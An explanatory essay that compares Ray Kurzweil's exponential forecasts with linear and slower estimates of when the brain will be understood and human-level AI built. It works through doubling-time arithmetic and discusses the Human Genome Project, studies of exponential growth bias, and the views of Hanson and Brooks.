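# Exponential and linear views of progress toward understanding the brain and building AI

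## What the two views claim

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, holds that technology improves exponentially, with each decade bringing about twice as much change as the last. Many neuroscientists, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and economists expect progress to continue at roughly today's pace, or to slow down as the remaining problems get harder. Depending on who is right, it could take a few years or more than a century to understand how the human brain works, or to build AI that can do the intellectual work people do.

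In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) recalls a Nobel laureate on a panel who dismissed worries about self-replicating nanotechnology (molecule-sized machines that build copies of themselves) because it would not appear for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a fair estimate at the rate of progress at the time, but said it would take only 25 years because that rate doubles every decade.

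In this account, both panelists thought the same amount of work remained, and their dates differ by 75 years because they assumed different rates of progress. Kurzweil doesn't name the laureate or report how the laureate arrived at a hundred years. The laureate may have extrapolated from the current pace, or just meant "not in our lifetimes". Kurzweil takes the estimate for an extrapolation. He calls this way of forecasting the "intuitive linear" view, in contrast to his own "historical exponential" view, and thinks nearly everyone holds it. He told an interviewer for the Academy of Achievement that most people assume the next 50 years will bring 50 years of progress at today's rate, even though they have lived through the acceleration themselves.

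### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly if it increases by the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it increases by the same factor. The time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double is its doubling time. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, uses these standard definitions and adds that some technologies show double exponential growth. In that case the growth rate itself grows exponentially, so each doubling takes less time than the last.

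All three quantities in the table below start at 1. The linear one gains 1 per decade, and the exponential one doubles every decade. The double exponential one doubles once in the first decade, twice in the second, four times in the third, and so on.

| Years from the start | Linear | Exponential | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | 128 |
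| 40 | 5 | 16 | 32,768 |
| 50 | 6 | 32 | 2,147,483,648 |

The three columns match at the ten-year mark. Kurzweil emphasizes that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight, so even experts who go by recent experience tend to project a straight line into the future. That's true, and it means a few years of data can fit a straight line even if progress is exponential. But data that fit an exponential for a few years don't show that the growth will continue.

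The double exponential is the boldest of these claims, and Kurzweil has described the evidence for it in two different ways. In 2001 he plotted the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers on a logarithmic graph, where each step up the axis multiplies the value, so ordinary exponential growth makes a straight line. He reported that the line curved upward, with the doubling time shrinking from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966) and then to one. But when he spoke to the radio program Science Friday about his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, he called the line "absolutely straight" over 81 years, which would make the growth ordinary exponential. The 81 years leave out the earliest machines, which may explain part of the difference, though his 2001 figures show the doubling time still shrinking well after 1950.

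A level is how much of something there is at a given moment, and a rate is how fast that amount changes. By Kurzweil's figures, the internet grew from 20,000 nodes (connected computers) to 80,000 in two years of the 1980s, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, again in two years, and the growth was widely noticed. The rate, in nodes per year, had risen a thousandfold, but the number of nodes quadrupled both times. In exponential growth, this growth factor stays constant over equal periods.

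People who hold the linear view expect technology to keep advancing at a constant rate. Pointing out how far technology has come therefore doesn't refute their view. To refute it, one would have to show that the rate has increased, as Kurzweil claims. He says that the "paradigm-shift rate", the speed at which one basic technical approach replaces another, doubles every decade.

Nodes and calculations per second are easy to count, but nobody has agreed on a unit for understanding the brain or for progress in general. That is probably why both sides measure progress in years ("a hundred years of progress at today's rate"), which makes their claims easy to state but hard to check.

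### Three different goals

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other cells using electrical pulses and chemicals. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Kurzweil estimates that a human brain has a hundred trillion connections. A connectome is a map of the neurons in all or part of a nervous system and the connections between them. A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's activity by copying its parts and their connections.

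People who argue about when we will "crack the brain" may have any of three goals in mind. The first is to explain how the activity of neurons produces memory, perception and thought. The second is to copy a brain by building a working emulation. That would take a connectome and a good description of how each kind of cell and synapse behaves, but not necessarily an explanation of how they together produce thought. The third is to build human-level AI, whether or not it resembles a brain.

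Success at one goal could help with the others. A good theory of the brain would show emulation builders which details they can leave out, and it might give AI designers a blueprint. But none of the goals strictly requires another. Kurzweil often illustrates doubling with the story of Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, who scorned computer chess in 1992 and lost to a computer five years later. The story also shows that engineers could beat a grandmaster without first finding out how a grandmaster's brain picks a move.

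The distinction matters because an objection to one goal may barely affect the others. Douglas Hofstadter, an AI researcher whom Kurzweil quotes, wondered whether human brains might be too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain surely is. If he's right, that seriously threatens the first goal but has little effect on the other two. Kurzweil replies that researchers have already modeled neurons and sizable regions of the brain, and that the models are rapidly becoming more complex. Whether this answers Hofstadter depends on the models. A model that reproduces what a region does, without anyone being able to say why it works, is progress toward a copy but doesn't address his doubt about understanding.

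A person can therefore take the exponential view of one goal and the linear view of another. David Linden, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University and a well-known critic of Kurzweil, grants that data about the brain accumulate exponentially but argues that understanding of it grows only linearly. Someone could just as consistently expect AI to match people within ten years and a worked-out theory of memory to take a hundred.

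Mixed views need extra justification because the goals share tools. Kurzweil complains of "scientist's pessimism", meaning that researchers absorbed in the details of today's problem forget how much better their instruments will be in a few years. Anyone who expects powerful AI soon and an understanding of the brain only much later has to explain why the AI would not speed up the neuroscience. One possible answer is that experiments on living animals take time, however clever the person or program that designs them.

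Kurzweil has given the same year for all three goals. He told WNYC Studios that by 2029 "we'll have finished the reverse engineering of the human brain", meaning that we'll have worked out its design by studying it. When O'Keefe (2013), in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, asked him how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, he said his answer had consistently been 2029. That is also his date for human-level AI. Using one date made sense under his 2005 plan, in which reverse engineering the brain was the way to get the software of human intelligence. But if engineers reach human-level AI another way, he could be right about AI and badly wrong about the brain.

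### Kurzweil and his two dates

Kurzweil became interested in computers in 1960, at age twelve, and became known for inventing reading machines. The biography accompanying his *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity* credits him as principal inventor of the first CCD flat-bed scanner, of software that recognizes print in any font, and of a machine that reads print aloud to blind people. He also holds the National Medal of Technology. He began forecasting to help with his inventions. In the 2005 book, he writes that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so he modeled how fast components were improving in order to design for the parts that would exist when a product came out. He is now a researcher at Google, with the title "AI Visionary". *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he also became an adviser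 to Subsense, a company that wants to link brains to computers using nanoparticles inhaled through the nose.

His standing dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity.

The first prediction, human-level AI by 2029, dates from 1999, and its meaning has shifted. For years Kurzweil tied it to the Turing test, in which a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He did so on the Lex Fridman Podcast and again in 2024 on Science Friday, where he added that it would probably happen sooner. According to a summary of a January 2026 podcast episode, posted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he now says that passing the Turing test only matches an ordinary person, whereas human-level AI needs expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights across them. He has therefore kept the date and made the target harder, which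 is less suspicious than making it easier, but the prediction's score still depends on which definition the scorer uses.

The singularity is harder to define. In 2005 Kurzweil described it as a future period in which technological change is so fast, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He took the word from mathematics and physics, where it involves infinities, but he says growth rates will stay finite and will only look vertical to people without enhancements. More recently he has described it as a merger. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2045, "once we have fully merged with AI", human intelligence will expand a millionfold, and that this is the singularity. The New Republic's *The Prophet*, a review of his 2024 book, calls the concept "somewhat hard to pin down by design". That seems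 fair, since rapid technological change and a merger of brains with machines are different things, and one could happen without the other.

The two predictions also rest on different technologies. The merger needs an interface between brain and computer that healthy people would be willing to use, and Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain's capillaries to provide it. Subsense, which is working toward something like this, was still experimenting on mice in September 2026 and had a non-functional mock-up of a cap to show visitors. The 2029 prediction doesn't depend on such an interface, since human-level AI could arrive without one. Kurzweil also differs from some earlier writers in putting sixteen years between the two dates. The mathematician Vernor Vinge, who did much to popularize the word "singularity", expected machines smarter than people to set off runaway change more or less at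 once.

Press reports in the autumn of 2026 said that Kurzweil stood by both dates, but they relied on older statements. In September the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* that he still held to 2029 and 2045, citing the 2024 book. In November a Croatian newspaper reprinted a *Popular Mechanics* article, Orf (2026), as *Ljudi će dosegnuti singularnost u roku od 19 godina*. The article draws on the same book, a TED talk and an interview with *The Guardian*, which PC Gamer had covered as news around the time the book came out.

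Kurzweil's new remarks in autumn 2026 contain no dates. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) quotes him in November as saying that human thinking "will expand exponentially", without giving a date. He had stated the dates himself earlier, 2045 in the MIT talk of October 2025 and 2029 on the podcast *Moonshots*. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him on *Moonshots* as saying "I still predict 2029" and reports that he thought Elon Musk's forecast of 2026 was too early for people to be convinced. The January 2026 summary gives both dates. He very likely still held them in late 2026, although the autumn headlines don't confirm it.

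### Who disagrees

"Linear" is Kurzweil's word for his opponents, and it fits some of them poorly. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that each advance in understanding a natural system turns up harder questions. They called this the complexity brake, and it implies that progress slows rather than continuing at a steady pace. Linden does expect strictly linear progress, but only in understanding the brain. On AI, the economist Robin Hanson comes closest to the label. He asked AI researchers how far their specialties had come in twenty years and extrapolated from their answers. Several such lines of reasoning lead to estimates of a century or more. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, another economist, Quiggin (2026), republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under a subtitle that likens superhuman AI to fusion power, as something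 always twenty years away.

Professional AI forecasters' estimates now span a much narrower range than 25 to 100 years. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Ege Erdil, who takes the slower view, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who takes the faster one. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. These milestones differ from Kurzweil's, so the dates aren't exactly comparable. Still, Kurzweil's 2029 date, which once looked wild, now falls between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's, and even Erdil's median is five years before Kurzweil's singularity.

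## How Kurzweil turns a hundred years of progress into twenty-five

Kurzweil's reply to the Nobel laureate rests on a short calculation. It uses one year of progress at today's rate as the unit and assumes that the rate doubles at the start of each decade, then holds steady until the next. The first decade, at twice today's rate, yields 20 units, and the second, at four times today's rate, yields 40. The third decade runs at eight times today's rate, so the remaining 40 units take five years, and a hundred years of progress at today's rate fits into 25.

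Over a full century, the same steps yield 20 + 40 + 80 and so on up to 10,240, which adds up to 20,460 years of progress. Kurzweil's claim that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at today's rate evidently comes from this sum. He doesn't show the working in his 2001 essay, but another of his figures also fits. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, he expected 10,000 years' worth of change in the next 90 years, and the steps give 10,220 for that period.

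The steps flatter the result a little, because they double the rate on the first day instead of over ten years. If each jump came at the end of its decade, the same work would take almost 34 years. A fairer version lets the rate rise smoothly. If D is the doubling time in years, the rate t years from now is 2^(t/D) times today's. Adding up that rate from now until year T (by integration) gives the total progress:

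progress = (D / ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. Call the remaining work W, counted in years at today's rate. Setting the progress equal to W and solving for T gives the conversion formula:

T = D × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / D)

With W at 100 and D at 10, T comes to about 30 years, and the whole century holds about 14,800 years of progress.

In a mailing-list post, *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, Fehlinger (2000) did a similar calculation after a friend asked how the 20,000 years of progress would be spread over the century. He chose a smooth curve that comes close to 20,000 by 2100, and found only 71 years of progress in the first 25 years and 108 in the first 30. A smooth curve reaches 100 in 25 years only if the doubling time is about 7.4 years, which would give roughly 125,000 years of progress over the century. For a fixed doubling time, Kurzweil's two figures agree only if the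 rate of progress rises in steps.

Kurzweil has also described the speedup in words that don't match steady doubling. In 2005 he wrote that the world would make twenty years of progress by 2014, and another twenty in the seven years after that. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Bess kept halving the interval and reached a few hours after fifteen rounds. If the halving continued, the intervals would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite around 2028. If the rate of progress instead doubles every ten years, the first three twenty-year portions take about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years, and later intervals shrink more and more gradually. Bess's objection therefore applies to Kurzweil's wording, not to exponential growth itself.

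### How much depends on the doubling time

Whether the answer is 25 or 30 years hardly matters to Kurzweil's argument. The choice of doubling time matters a great deal.

| Doubling time of the rate | Time for 100 years of work | Time for 1,000 years of work | Progress in a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 61 years | 14,800 years |
| 20 years | 43 years | 103 years | 890 years |
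| 40 years | 58 years | 168 years | 270 years |
| Never doubles | 100 years | 1,000 years | 100 years |

Lengthening the doubling time from ten years to twenty adds only 13 years to the hundred-year task, but it cuts the century's progress by a factor of more than sixteen. The "20,000 years" is therefore far more sensitive to the assumed doubling time than the "25 years", though Kurzweil usually presents them together. Even the slowest doubling in the table reduces the laureate's hundred years to 58.

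The estimate of the remaining work can be wrong too. Fehlinger's example is Robert Heinlein's novel *The Door Into Summer*, written in 1956, which has household robots by 1970. They still hadn't arrived in 2000, after what Fehlinger estimated as about 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate. Heinlein's guess was too early because the job was much bigger than it looked, and faster progress hadn't made up the difference. The formula can't be used to work out how much work remains, but it does reduce the effect of a wrong estimate, since with a ten-year doubling, ten times as much work takes only about twice as long.

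Kurzweil doesn't always rely on the conversion. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they wanted without gaining weight. Kurzweil answered that it would take five to ten. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, fifty years of work takes about 18 years if the rate rises in steps, or 22 if it rises smoothly. Kurzweil based his much shorter estimate on an experiment in which researchers had blocked a gene in mice, and on drugs he knew were in development.

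### Where the ten-year figure comes from

A rate that doubles every ten years grows by about 7% a year. *How Much Progress?*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that at this rate of growth, the decade from 1992 to 2002 would have held as much progress as the previous million years. This is true of any quantity that has always doubled at a steady pace, because each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The post concludes that Kurzweil must be "wildly wrong".

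Kurzweil says the acceleration has itself sped up, so the doubling time was not always ten years. He credits the 20th century with about 25 years of progress at the rate of 2000. With a constant ten-year doubling and a smooth curve, all of history up to 2000 would come to only 14 such years. But for the 20th century to contain 25, its rate must have doubled about every 18 years on average. If that average had continued, the laureate's hundred years of work would take about 41 years.

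So the case for ten years depends on recent evidence. In 2001 Kurzweil offered mostly broad comparisons, for instance that the first twenty years of the 20th century saw more advancement than all of the 19th, without saying how he measured advancement. In 2005 he gave figures for how long new communications technologies took to reach a quarter of Americans. The telephone took 35 years, the radio 31 and the World Wide Web 7. By his figures, adoption times shrank by 7.4% a year between the mobile phone and the Web, a rate that would halve them in about nine years.

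Over the longer period from radio to the Web, adoption times halved only about every 44 years. At that rate, the formula gives 60 years for a hundred years of work. Kurzweil reasonably prefers the later figure because adoption times had been shrinking faster all century. But that figure comes from a single pair of products, and the Web spread through computers and telephone lines that many households already had.

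A more serious problem with the unit is that adoption times measure how fast people take up a finished product, whereas the laureate was asked to believe in a machine that nobody knew how to build. People could adopt new products twice as fast without researchers solving problems any faster.

In *Kurzweilomics*, the economist Kling (2005) applied the doubling to labor productivity (output per worker), which governments measure. He reasoned that if innovation drives productivity, and the rate of innovation doubles every decade, then productivity growth should double too. From 3.5% a year in the decade ending in 2005, it would rise to an average of 7% in the next decade and 14% in the one after that, making output per worker more than seven times as high in 2025 as in 2005. US productivity growth instead stayed in the low single digits. Kurzweil's defenders can say that economic statistics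 miss much of what technology does for people, and the inference from innovation to productivity was Kling's own, but the ten-year doubling still has not passed any test.

### The Human Genome Project

Kurzweil often uses the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence all human DNA, to show how linear forecasts fail. In the version published in The Christian Science Monitor's *Expect exponential progress*, researchers had collected only 1% of the genome in the mid-1990s, halfway through a 15-year project. But the amount was doubling every year, and seven doublings turn 1% into 128%. The project finished two years early.

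Kurzweil's account of the critics varies. In the 2001 essay, they calculated that sequencing the genome would take thousands of years at the speed of the time. In the 2005 version, which *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* quotes, they are biochemists who had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of the genome and expected to need a century. In the Long Now Foundation's summary, the skeptics thought at year ten that events were proving them right. Kurzweil names none of them in these versions.

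The 2005 version undercuts his point. At one ten-thousandth a year, sequencing the genome at a constant rate would take 10,000 years. Biochemists who expected it to take a century must already have assumed an enormous speedup, roughly equivalent to output doubling every eleven years, so they were thinking exponentially but with too long a doubling time. The simpler flaw in the year-ten version is that year ten was 2000, when the sequencing centers completed their draft of the genome.

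NHGRI (2003), the US government's genome research institute, recalls that many scientists were "deeply skeptical" when the Human Genome Project began in 1990, given its tight timetable and budget. The project finished in April 2003, two and a half years ahead of schedule.

Kurzweil's curve roughly fits the last years of the Human Genome Project. NHGRI's 1998 plan put the finished share of the genome at about 6%. Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* gives a "disappointing" 10% for the same year, following an account by Bob Waterston, who ran one of the main sequencing centers. The 15-year project was halfway through in 1998, so Kurzweil's 1% belongs a few years before the midpoint. Four doublings take 6% to 96%, and the project took about four and a half years to get there.

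However, a person extrapolating from the output of the early 1990s could not have predicted this, because the managers later changed the project's focus. Sequencing became the major emphasis only in the plan for 1998 to 2003, according to *New goals for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (1998). The paper reports that the project had by then met all the major goals of its previous five-year plan, so the small share of finished sequence did not mean it was failing. The managers also changed the order of work. *Human Genome Project Goals for 1998–2003* called for a rough draft of 90% of the genome by the end of 2001, with only a third of it in finished form. The centers also bought better sequencing machines.

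Money played some part. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US funding for the Human Genome Project rose from $86.7 million in 1990 to $303.8 million in 1998 and $437 million in 2003. Between 1998 and 2003, funding rose 44% while the finished share of the genome rose about sixteenfold, so the total budget explains little of the rapid progress in those years. But the total is a poor guide to spending on sequencing, because the laboratory's *Human Genome Project Budget* puts human sequencing at only a small fraction of the 13-year total. Managers could have multiplied spending on sequencing many times without changing the total much.

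Kurzweil could fairly reply that he expects each generation of technology to supply better machines. The project shows that a forecast based on current output can be wrong by a factor of hundreds, but it is not evidence that progress in general doubles every ten years, since the doubling time here was about one year. The project was also unusually easy to forecast. The researchers knew roughly how many letters they had to read and had a method that worked, so anyone could say that 1% was done.

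### Do people underestimate exponential growth?

People do underestimate exponential growth. In experiments by Wagenaar and Sagaria in 1975, people saw the start of an exponential series, in numbers or as a graph, and continued it by intuition. According to the summary in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, they applied a constant growth factor but typically used less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a quantity doubles at every step, someone who uses exactly a fifth of the exponent will expect it to grow by about 15% per step. After ten steps, they will expect it to be four times as large, when it will actually be 1,024 times as large. Giving people more data points didn't help, but reversing the series so that it decreased did. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that about a quarter of people got the numerical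 version of that reversed task right.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, named the error "exponential growth bias" and found that people with it underestimate a loan's interest rate when they infer it from the loan's other terms. They also underestimate how much savings will grow. Households with a stronger bias borrow more and save less. In a laboratory experiment, Levy and Tasoff (2017), in *Exponential-growth bias and overconfidence*, found that people were also overconfident in their answers and in their ability to get them right with a spreadsheet.

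In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 online volunteers graphs of a made-up virus's cases over 20 days and asked them to estimate the number on day 30. The study ran in April 2020, when news of a spreading epidemic was everywhere, yet the volunteers underestimated the growth on ordinary axes. On logarithmic axes, which straighten the curve, their estimates were about right for the slowest growth rate, an average of 31% a day, but the advantage mostly disappeared at the fastest rates. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) tested 521 people, who extended straight lines accurately but frequently underestimated exponential curves.

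This is good evidence for Kurzweil's remark that people find exponential growth hard to grasp, but it doesn't show that a scientist who says "a hundred years" has made that mistake. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had generated the curves. Whether progress toward understanding the brain follows an exponential curve is disputed, and if it doesn't, a linear forecast could be correct even if the forecaster misunderstands exponential growth.

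The volunteers were also guessing how one visible series would continue. A neuroscientist may arrive at a century by thinking about which experiments nobody can yet do. And experts miss in the other direction too. Fehlinger cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom *Life* magazine quoted in 1970 as expecting, within a few years, a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. (Minsky later called the remark a joke.)

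Kurzweil's conversion can also count the same acceleration twice. The biochemists in his 2005 story had already allowed for faster sequencing when they estimated a century, so shrinking their hundred years to 25 would apply a second speedup. Even 25 years would have been too long, because sequencing sped up far more than they had allowed for, but the calculation would still have been wrong. The conversion is sound only when the hundred-year estimate is based on a constant rate of progress, as it is in Robin Hanson's survey of AI researchers, where the extrapolation is explicit.

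## Where estimates of a century or more come from

Robin Hanson reached an estimate of a century or more by explicitly extrapolating past progress in a straight line. Others, such as the roboticist Rodney Brooks, think human-level AI needs discoveries that nobody has made yet. In the largest surveys of AI researchers, changing the wording of the question moves the typical answer from a few decades to about a century.

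### Hanson's extrapolation

Hanson did AI research from 1985 to 1993 and presented a paper at a 2012 conference on probability in AI. In a blog post about it, *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human abilities in 20 years, without noticeably speeding up. Over 30 years he saw a slowdown, because one of the big advances, a book by Judea Pearl, had come out in 1988. A few others with 20 years in the field roughly agreed with him. He concluded that at current rates human-level AI was probably at least a century away, "and maybe a great many centuries".

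If a field covers 5% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 400 years at the same rate, leaving 380 to go. If it covers 10%, 180 years remain. Hanson gave a similar range in IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017). He expected computers as capable as the brain in two to four centuries, or within about a century if brain emulation works.

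He kept asking experts he met his question until 2017. He asked about each field as people had thought of it 20 years earlier, because with hindsight anyone can define a field around whatever has gone well since. This table lists most of the answers.

| Year | Expert | Field | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
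| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
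| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given |

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, keeps a similar list in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The summary at the top mentions only one expert who saw acceleration, but the table below it has four. All four of those reports date from 2014 or later, while all the reports of an unchanged pace date from 2012. Hanson seems to have started asking just before the change became visible.

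### 372 years or 36

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applied Hanson's arithmetic to all the answers he had collected and got a median of 372 years, counted from 2020. A 5% answer from 2012 gives this figure, because 5% in 20 years implies 400 years in total, and 28 of those had passed by 2020. AI Impacts did the same with its own 2016 survey, in which machine learning researchers estimated how far their area had come since they joined it, and got a median of 36 years.

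Much of the gap is associated with experience. Hanson asked only people who had spent at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, answers implied 24 more years among researchers with under 10 years in their area, 86 among those with at least 10, and 142 among those with at least 20. Both of the longest estimates come from small samples, with eight people in that last group and about 15 in Hanson's.

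The veterans may have given longer estimates without being more pessimistic. When progress speeds up, someone with 20 years in the field averages the slow years with the fast ones, while a newcomer has seen only the fast ones. But if the rate of progress doubled every ten years, the veteran's extrapolation would be only about 1.6 times as long as that of a colleague with five years in the field. The actual gap between the most and least experienced groups was about sixfold, so either progress had sped up much more abruptly or the newcomers overrated the advances they had seen.

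A later survey gives some support to the averaging explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers' time in the field made no significant difference to the dates they gave in 2023 when asked directly for one. If veterans were simply more pessimistic, their dates should have been later.

The two samples also covered different fields. The 2016 survey went to authors at machine learning conferences, while Hanson's experts included people in analogical reasoning and knowledge representation. AI Impacts points out that a machine learning sample may miss fields that human-level AI turns out to need. Hanson's list may equally have given too much weight to approaches that AI could do without.

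Linear extrapolation can also produce estimates well under a century. Grace and colleagues repeated the calculation with the 2023 answers, ignoring any acceleration, and got a median of 19 years. Hanson's estimates of centuries came from the small percentages his experts gave. Researchers surveyed later, most of whom had far less experience, gave larger percentages.

### What the straight line assumes

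Kurzweil's conversion was designed for estimates like Hanson's. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, 372 years of work takes about 47 years, which moves the date from 2392 to 2067. If the rate doubles every 20 years, the work takes about 76 years. But the experts who answered in 2012 had said that progress was not accelerating. Anyone who converts their figures accepts their judgment of how far their fields had come but rejects their judgment of the pace.

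Critics of Hanson's method also object that it assumes continued growth in computing power. In the 20 years that his first respondents were judging, the computing power available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. If progress continues "at the same rate" because conditions stay the same, computing power must keep growing at that rate too. Over 372 years, that means more than 18 further thousandfold increases, or a factor of about 10^56.

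A more careful version assumes that the world economy grows by 3.5% a year and that the price of computing falls tenfold every 7.7 years, which makes the factor about 10^53. OpenAI's GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took around 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so by the 2390s the largest training run would use about 10^76. That is more than ordinary computers could perform with all the energy that has ever reached the Earth, even at the limit physics sets for their efficiency. It is also vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains, so the critics conclude that the extrapolation must be wrong.

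Estimates of a century or more may arise because a field seems to have covered little of the distance until late in the process. Suppose an ability has to grow from 1 to 1,000 and doubles every decade. It reaches 100, a tenth of the target, after 66 years, and the remaining nine tenths take only another 33. An expert who projected the average pace of those 66 years forward would expect to wait about 600 more years. If progress is exponential, a field that has covered 5 or 10% of the distance may be fairly close to the end.

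The objection is weaker if computing power isn't what holds AI back. Someone who thinks the field lacks ideas can answer that researchers wouldn't know what to do with 10^76 operations. Hanson seems to accept very large requirements. He has measured the remaining progress as about twenty doublings of the world economy over three centuries. But that makes his forecast about how much investment AI needs, and AI would arrive sooner if investment grew faster than the economy. Investment did grow faster in the 2010s, when the computing power used to train the largest models increased about tenfold a year for several years.

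### How Hanson's fields stand now

At a constant pace, a field that covered 5 to 10% of the distance in 20 years would have covered another 3.5 to 7% between 2012 and 2026. Cardie's 20% for language, the highest estimate in the table, would have risen to about a third. But language models now write, translate and answer questions at or above the level of most people. Analogy, Mitchell's field, has also advanced much faster than her estimate of 5% implied. Researchers long studied it with letter puzzles (if *a* becomes *ab*, what does *z* become?). By the early 2020s a general-purpose language model could solve most of these puzzles, though they are only a small part of analogical reasoning.

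Robots' hands have improved much less. On the blog that carries his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that today's humanoid robots won't learn to be dexterous, despite the huge sums invested in them. Dollar's "under 1%" for grasping may therefore have been a better guide than Cardie's 20% for language.

Progress in two of the fields is hard to judge. Language models readily explain their answers, which looks like enormous progress from Husfeldt's half a percent, but their explanations may not give the real reasons. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that only 20% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave better than even odds that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. Meese studies human vision, and if his 5% referred to how well scientists understand it, better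 image recognition by computers doesn't count as progress.

Linear extrapolation has therefore failed badly for language but may still hold for physical skill. Hanson can fairly point out that a broadly capable AI would need human-level ability in most fields, so slow fields affect its arrival date more than fast ones.

### Breakthroughs that nobody has made

Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, reached his long estimate without extrapolating. For *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews, Martin Ford asked 23 people in AI by what year human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined to answer, and most of the rest wanted to stay anonymous. Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks the latest, 2200, and both agreed to be named. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's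 date "nonsense" and expected machines to be only as smart as a mouse by then.

In *An Analogy For The State Of AI*, Brooks calls himself an outlier who usually predicts a wait ten or twenty times as long as the next most pessimistic expert does. He wasn't that unusual among Ford's interviewees, whose 18 guesses averaged 2099, according to Luckbox's *When Will Science Achieve AI*. Without Kurzweil and Brooks the average is still about 2097, and Ford's list also includes 2036 and 2038, so some of the anonymous guesses must have been later than 2100.

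Brooks's main reason is that researchers don't know how to produce some of the abilities a human-level machine would need. In the interview with Ford, which Luckbox excerpted, he says that an AI equivalent to a person would need a person's full awareness. In the 1980s and 1990s he belonged to a community that worked on simulating how animals adapt. He sees little progress since then and thinks nobody can say how it will be done. He told Ford that "some things just take hundreds of years to achieve."

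Brooks's second reason is the field's record. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence* (2018), he noted that people had been trying to build AI for 62 years and mocked the idea that all the necessary breakthroughs were about to arrive. Later parts of the essay list seven capabilities that AI could "hardly do at all" and propose four research goals based on what children can do.

These lists are more useful than the date, because people can check whether machines have gained the abilities. The date is not based on a calculation. According to Axios, Brooks has also said that AI is only 1% of the way to human intelligence. If 62 years of work covered 1%, the rest would take more than 6,000 years at the same pace. To finish by 2200, the field would have to average about 34 times its past pace, so Brooks too expects progress to speed up. Applying Kurzweil's conversion to Brooks's 182 years would count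 that speedup twice.

Part of the disagreement is about the goal. When IEEE Spectrum asked when computers would be as capable as the brain, Brooks changed the question to when they would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered well over 100 years. Kurzweil answered the original question and named the areas where people were still superior. A machine could meet Kurzweil's standard without being conscious. Brooks was no more optimistic in January 2026, when Hiltzik quoted him in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots* as saying that even a robot that seems as intelligent and attentive as a dog is "so much harder than most people imagine".

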